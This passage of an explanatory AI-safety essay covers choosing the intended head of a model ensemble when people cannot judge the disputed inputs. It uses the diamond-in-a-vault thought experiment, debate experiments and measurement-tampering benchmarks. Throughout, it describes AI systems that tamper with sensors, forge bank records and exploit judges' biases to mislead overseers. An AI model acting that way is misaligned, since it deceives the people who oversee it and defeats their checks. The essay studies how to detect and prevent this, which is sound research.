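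Two of the datasets that Lee and colleagues used are harder to judge, because recognising a tumour in a tissue sample or a collapsed lung on an X-ray takes medical training. But they selected heads using the labels that came with the datasets, so they did not test whether people could have supplied those labels. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on tumour images from a hospital that was not in the source data. This shows that the ensemble contained a good head, but it does not show that an untrained person could have found it.

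An ordinary task such as labelling X-rays could come to resemble the diamond example if the labeller is untrained. Someone who notices the drains but cannot see a collapsed lung might label every X-ray with a drain "collapsed" and every other X-ray "normal". These labels would match the drain head on every disputed X-ray. A radiologist's labels would favour the disease head, so the remedy here is to ask someone better qualified, but there may be nobody qualified to judge the vault's most complicated actions.

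In one of Lee and colleagues' celebrity-face tasks, the intended label was "attractive" and the unintended feature was smiling. Attractiveness is a matter of opinion, so the intended head is a head that predicts what people think. In the diamond example, by contrast, the diamond is either in the vault or not, whatever anyone believes.

Tests of measurement tampering, in which an AI system can interfere with the evidence its overseers rely on, resemble this problem more closely. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* describes detecting tampering as a special case of eliciting latent knowledge, since a system that tampers successfully has information its overseers lack. Researchers who build such a benchmark know the real outcome, so they can check whether a method selects the right head even when the measurements are misleading.

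## What could select the intended head when people cannot judge the disputed inputs?

When people's labels lean towards the wrong head, a developer needs either better labels or a way to choose a head without labels. The developer can get better labels by using disputed inputs that people find easy to judge, investigating what really happened, or helping people judge. Without labels, the developer can use knowledge of how the wrong head errs, or examine the heads' rules instead of their outputs.

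### Labelling the easiest disputed inputs

Active querying in DivDis picks the inputs on which the heads disagree most confidently, whether or not a person can tell what those inputs show. A developer could instead search for the disputed inputs that are easiest to judge. In the example where two thirds of the disputed bird pictures are murky, about 167 are still clear, and labeling a few of those is enough to select the bird head.

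The value of an easy input can be calculated. Suppose one of two heads is always right on disputed inputs, and people label an input correctly with probability a. If each head is equally likely to be the intended one, the label gives this much information about which one it is:

I = d × (1 − H(a)), where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

Here d is 1 if the heads disagree on the input and 0 if they agree. A label gives 0.71 bits for a clear picture that people label correctly 95% of the time, about 100 times as much as the 0.007 bits it gives for a murky picture that they label correctly 55% of the time.

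Easy inputs on which all the heads agree don't help select a head, because d is zero. The heads probably agree on the easiest pictures in the bird pool, since these show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land.

The same problem arises with the diamond in the vault. Christiano and colleagues imagine producing easy cases by letting a weak AI system operate the vault, so that people can follow every action, including clumsy attempts to tamper with the camera. But the direct translator and the human simulator agree on all such cases.

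People's confidence can help find easy inputs, but not on every task. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read a debate between AI systems and then picked the true one of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic. They were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when they put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. To have a 95% chance of selecting a head that is always right, a developer would need about 50 answers at 61.3% accuracy, but only nine at 75.0%. People were that confident in only 27.6% of their answers, so the developer would have to collect about 33 answers to get nine confident ones.

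*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) found no such benefit with experts who predicted the results of A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of something, such as a web page, to different visitors and measures which does better. When the experts were highly confident, they were right 49.3% of the time.

Labelling only easy inputs also assumes that the head that does best on them will do best on hard ones. Suppose a third head relies on the bird when it is clearly visible and on the scenery when it isn't. That head would disagree with the bird head only on murky pictures, so labels on clear pictures could not distinguish the two.

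### Paying for the truth or waiting for it

A developer can also get the correct labels from further tests or later outcomes. If the heads classify a patient's X-ray differently, for example, a doctor can order a CT scan or wait to see how the patient's condition develops. This can be practical even when each label is expensive, because selection often needs only a few.

The A/B tests are a good example because people predict the results badly, but a company can get the results by running the test. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* describes an earlier survey in which more than 200 practitioners tried to predict eight real tests, with a prize for getting six right. Nobody won, and the average score was 2.3. In the paper's own study, experts were right 48.5% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 experts was right on 24 of 50 tests. The paper attributes this to errors the experts shared, which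 voting cannot remove.

A company with two heads that predict test results could therefore run a few of the tests on which the heads disagree and keep the head that predicts the results better. Each test would need enough visitors to give a reliable result. The company should not choose between the heads by consulting more experts instead.

Waiting does not help if the developer never acts on the disputed inputs. Suppose the vault's AI system is allowed to carry out a plan only when both heads output "safe". It will never carry out a disputed plan, so no outcome will show which head was right. The developer would have to run some disputed plans deliberately, perhaps in a copy of the vault with a worthless stone inside. This works only if the copy is realistic enough and the plan cannot do damage outside it.

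An investigation can also reach the wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues consider adding many independent cameras and sensors to the vault. They think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because a capable system might find a plan that defeats every sensor. Developers would then have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own system. A head that had learned to predict what the sensors show instead of where the diamond is would match the results of every investigation that relied on those sensors.

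### Helping people to judge

AI systems could help people judge inputs that they would get wrong alone. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. To choose between two heads, a developer could have two debaters each defend one head's label on a disputed input. The method assumes that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one.

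Carro and colleagues tested this with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In a debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. For comparison, some people instead saw a consultancy, in which a single AI system argued for one answer that could be true or false. The table shows how often people picked the true statement.

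| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote of a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The three improvements after debate were statistically significant, but the change after consultancy was not. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from individual answers. When groups discussed the debate before answering again, their accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

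The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% matters for selection mainly because it crosses 50%. Suppose one head is always right on such questions and the other is always wrong. At the lower accuracy, a majority vote of 15 independent answers would select the right head about a quarter of the time, and adding more answers would reduce that chance. At the higher accuracy, 15 answers would select it about 73% of the time, and about 115 would raise that to 95%. With weighted votes, about 27 group decisions would be enough to reach 95%.

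The comparison with consultancy is less clear than it looks in the table. People who read debates started ten percentage points below those who saw a consultancy and finished nine points above them, so their lower starting point may explain part of their gain.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged factual claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. The claims were about COVID-19, and the result held both for people with mainstream views about the disease and for people with sceptical ones. When the single adviser argued against the initial beliefs of people with mainstream views, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. A developer should therefore not let an AI system argue for only one head's label.

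Debate does not always help. Carro and colleagues' review of earlier experiments reports that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer on their own. Results were also mixed when AI models replaced the human judges. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

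A debater can also win by exploiting people's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: repeating an early piece of information to anchor the judge, reasoning with a logical fallacy, using jargon, or simply writing more. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

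The order of speaking had an even larger effect. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. If the debater for the wrong head always spoke first, collecting more verdicts would make the wrong choice more likely. Alternating the order would remove this bias, but average accuracy would be about 52%. At that accuracy, it would take about 1,700 verdicts to have a 95% chance of selecting a head that is always right. Accuracy could fall further, to about 43%, if the debater for the wrong head used tricks and the other did not.

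These results probably overstate how well such tricks would work for an ordinary debater, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. But an AI system trained to win debates might find more effective tricks. Only 30% of people correctly identified the side using a trick, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. Asking judges to check the evidence for each claim might therefore help, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

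Christiano and colleagues raise a problem that would remain even if AI assistants were honest and helped people learn as much as possible. Training a network to predict something may cost much less than training one that can also explain it. For example, a future network might predict how proteins fold long before developers could afford to train an assistant that teaches people why they fold that way. The system that guards the vault could then tamper with the camera in a way that people could not learn about within the developer's budget. Even with the assistants' help, people would still mislabel the inputs that show this tampering, and a head that predicted their beliefs would still match their labels.

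### Knowing which way the wrong head errs

Some wrong heads err in only one direction. If an AI agent tampers with measurements only to hide bad outcomes, the developer can select the intended head without any labels by keeping the one that outputs "bad" where the heads differ.

Daniels and colleagues tested this idea with ACE on datasets from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). Each dataset has a trusted part, where all the measurements are correct, and an untrusted part, where some are not. A real positive has good measurements and a good outcome, while a fake positive has equally good measurements but a bad outcome.

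In the first dataset, Diamond in a Vault, each example is a short program in which a "robber" and a "protector" change the contents of a vault. The three measurements are the greatest hardness in the vault, the greatest shine, and whether a printed description of the contents includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber's code removes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. The protector's code has already changed how the vault reports its shine and contents, so all three measurements indicate that the diamond is still there.

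The second dataset, Generated Stories, consists of stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI system that has to earn a certain profit. In some of them, the system forges bank records instead. GPT-4 also produces the measurements by predicting what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, phoning the bank, and examining the transaction records. GPT-4's answer to a separate question about whether the money is really in the account serves as the true outcome.

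Daniels and colleagues started with language models already trained to predict the measurements, CodeGen-350M for the vault programs and Pythia-1B for the stories. They then trained two heads, using the trusted examples as source data and the untrusted examples as unlabelled target data. About 10% of the untrusted examples were fake positives, so they ran ACE on the assumption that the heads should differ on at least 10% of the target data.

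They also changed ACE to allow only one kind of disagreement, in which the first head moves towards "bad" and the second towards "good". The developer therefore knows before training to keep the first head. DivDis does not assign these roles, but the developer can identify the intended head after training as the one that outputs "bad" where the heads disagree.

Daniels and colleagues scored each method by its AUROC (also called AUC), averaged over eight random seeds. Here, AUROC measures how well a head rates real positives above fake ones. On Diamond in a Vault, ACE came within 1% of the best method. On Generated Stories, it did much better than two simple baselines, one trained only on trusted examples and one that predicted whether all the measurements would be good. DivDis also beat these baselines on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories.

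Probing for evidence of tampering, a technique designed for this task, performed best on both datasets, with an AUROC of 0.985 on the vault programs and 0.961 on the stories. The method trains a simple classifier to tell failed tampering attempts from trusted examples. If the vault's hardness reads "good" but its shine reads "bad", for example, someone has probably tried to tamper and only partly succeeded. The classifier also detects tampering that succeeded completely. Roger and colleagues had reported lower AUROCs for this method, 0.95 and 0.86, so small differences in training may matter.

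ACE does not use these inconsistencies, so it is better suited to an agent that is too skilled to leave traces of failed attempts. But neither dataset contained only such agents. Of the untrusted vault programs that Roger and colleagues generated for training, 15% had some good and some bad measurements.

The stories also show that classifiers trained on easy cases can do worse than chance on difficult ones. When Roger and colleagues trained classifiers only on the trusted stories, some scored clearly below 0.5, which means they tended to rate fake positives above real ones. The trusted stories were short and simple, while in the difficult ones the AI system often did things that sounded like tampering but really made money, such as hacking.

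Choosing the head that outputs "bad" can fail when sensors make a good outcome look bad. Roger and colleagues included stories in which someone else tampers with the audit to make the AI system look unsuccessful. The AUROC covers only examples where all the measurements are good, so it does not measure how well the method handles these stories.

The rule also favours heads that are too cautious. Suppose the camera shows the diamond in 1,000 cases and someone has stolen it in 100 of them. The direct translator outputs "stolen" only in those 100 cases. Another head outputs "stolen" whenever the plan is complicated, which happens in the same 100 cases and in 200 safe ones. Wherever the two heads differ, the cautious head outputs "stolen", so the rule selects it. This mistake is safer than missing a theft, but it makes the developer reject 200 good plans. People might catch the mistake by labelling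 a few complicated plans that they can follow.

A developer may also recognise the wrong head by what it predicts. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, one of ACE's developers, discusses an AI system trained on videos of happy people. The hypothesis that its goal is to produce such videos fits the training data perfectly. He thinks developers can rule this hypothesis out fairly easily, and that the next best one would be about actual human happiness. He says he strongly believes this, but that nobody has yet proved it.

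### How many rules resemble the truth?

Choosing a head would be easier if there were only a few plausible candidates for the truth. In 2022, Collin Burns argued that this may be so inside large language models. Whether a statement is true helps predict the text that follows it, so a model's internal activity may represent truth in a simple form. The model might also represent what people would say, and perhaps what a dishonest AI system would say, but representing hundreds of other versions of the truth would do little to help it predict text.

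If a developer could find all these candidates, choosing among them would take very little information. Choosing between two takes one bit, and choosing among 1,024 takes ten. Burns expected the developer to need between one and three bits.

Burns and three colleagues had developed a way to search for such candidates, called contrast-consistent search. For a question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", they give the model one version that ends with the answer "yes" and another that ends with "no". A simple classifier, called a probe, turns the model's internal activity on each version into a probability that the answer is true. If these probabilities are p₊ and p₋, training lowers this loss:

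L = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for opposite answers. The second term penalises a probe that gives both answers a probability of 0.5. The loss, which uses no labels, is therefore zero when the probe gives one answer a probability of 1 and the other 0.

A probe that predicts human beliefs can pass the same test. Someone fooled by the camera believes that "yes" is true and "no" is false, so a probe for this person's beliefs also has a loss of zero. Burns suggested distinguishing it from a probe for the model's own knowledge by asking questions that the model can answer and people can't. The probe for human beliefs should give both answers a probability of about 0.5, for a loss of 0.25, while the probe for the model's knowledge should still give one answer a probability near 1 and the other near 0. This would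 identify the intended probe without requiring anyone to know the answers.

Critics objected that the number of candidates could be enormous. One gave the simple example of a model that represents each of d facts along its own dimension, and the negation of each fact as the same point with the opposite sign. A probe can give each fact either a positive or a negative value, and the fact's negation gets the opposite value. All 2ᵈ combinations pass the consistency test. With 1,000 facts, a developer would need 1,000 bits to pick out the intended combination, which amounts to labelling every fact.

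The critic did not expect real models to work exactly like this, but thought they might represent groups of facts, such as those one political party accepts and another rejects, and that a probe could combine these groups in many ways. Another participant replied that a model's size limits the number of features it can represent. This does not fully answer the objection, because a probe can combine existing features into a rule the model never uses.

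Images raise a similar difficulty. Armstrong points out in the AXRP interview that even a picture of two handwritten digits, one above the other, contains hundreds of usable features, since every curve of a zero can help distinguish it from a one. Which features matter depends on the unlabelled data. If the data include pictures with a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits become separate candidates, but the curves within each digit still occur together. Choosing among hundreds of candidates would take only eight to ten bits, so Burns's argument could hold against this version of the objection.

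Experiments have given the search method only modest support. Its accuracy averaged 71%, compared with 67% for asking the model directly. The researchers used the correct test answers to decide which end of the probe's scale meant "true", so its measured accuracy could never fall below 50%. Researchers later found that the method did no better than other methods that group the model's internal activity without labels. Most of its success seems to come from comparing the "yes" and "no" versions rather than from the consistency requirement. Researchers also proved that arbitrary features can meet that requirement, and found that the probe sometimes detects another prominent feature of the text instead of truth.

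These findings are stronger evidence against this search method than against the idea that models contain only a few truth-like features. But the original experiments did not test whether the method could separate what a model represents as true from what people would say, as a developer would need it to do here.

### Judging a hypothesis in plain language

People may be able to judge a rule even when they can't judge its outputs. In a proposal called imitative generalization, a program searches for a description of the world that helps people make good predictions. If each description is a text z, the program can look for the text with the highest score:

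score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P(z) is how plausible people find the text z before they see any data. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that they would give input xᵢ its correct label yᵢ if they accepted the text. The sum runs over the source data. Asking people about every possible text would take too long, so a model learns to imitate their answers.

In the bird example, one text might describe the bills and feet of waterbirds, while another might be "A waterbird is any bird pictured over water." When the correlation is complete, people using either text will label every source picture correctly, so the sums are equal and the choice depends on P(z). Nobody who knows what a waterbird is would accept the second text, so people can reject the background rule without labelling any disputed pictures. They can then use the first text to label new pictures.

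The method assumes that people can write down and understand the intended rule. A short text may be enough for birds, but a description of everything that could happen in the vault might be too long for one person to read. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine people working with AI assistants. They call the proposal even more speculative than other ways of using such assistants and report no experiment with it.

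Their main objection is that the most predictive description may not contain familiar concepts. People want to know whether the diamond is in the vault, but the best description might refer only to things they have no words for, not to diamonds or robbers. People could then predict exactly what the camera will show and still be unable to label the diamond as safe or stolen.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the program code of a simulation in which we live. Finding the parts of the code that correspond to ordinary objects might take a few years, whereas discovering the rules from scratch would have taken tens of thousands of years. The right match might also be obvious once found, but Christiano and colleagues could not describe a procedure by which people would recognise it in every case. Training a network to find the match could again produce a human simulator.

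### When the wrong head matches human belief exactly

If the wrong head always outputs what people believe and the intended head is always right, people are wrong about every disputed input. Choosing easier inputs then cannot help people identify the intended head, because they are confidently wrong about any disputed input that seems easy.

Investigation and debate still work if they reveal something that changes people's minds, such as an empty pedestal when someone opens the vault. The new labels then favour the intended head over one that predicts what people believed beforehand, but not over one that predicts what they will believe afterwards.

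A developer who knows which way people err can choose between heads without human labels. If people can mistake a stolen diamond for a safe one but never the reverse, the human simulator outputs "safe" and the direct translator outputs "stolen" wherever they differ. The developer can keep the head that outputs "stolen", as long as the ensemble has no overcautious head that this rule would prefer. A developer who somehow knew that the ensemble contained only these two heads could even ask people for labels and keep the head that the labels contradict.

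Burns's comparison of confidence could also work when people cannot judge the disputed inputs, although the consistency test could not. The comparison needs questions on which people are unsure, and it fails if another head is confident for bad reasons.

Imitative generalization could work because people would judge rules rather than whether the diamond is there. They could read the rule "Output what someone watching the video would believe" and recognise that it is not what they want. But the heads of an ensemble are networks, not text, so people would need an accurate description of each head's rule. If the description of the human simulator made it sound like the direct translator, people could select it by mistake.
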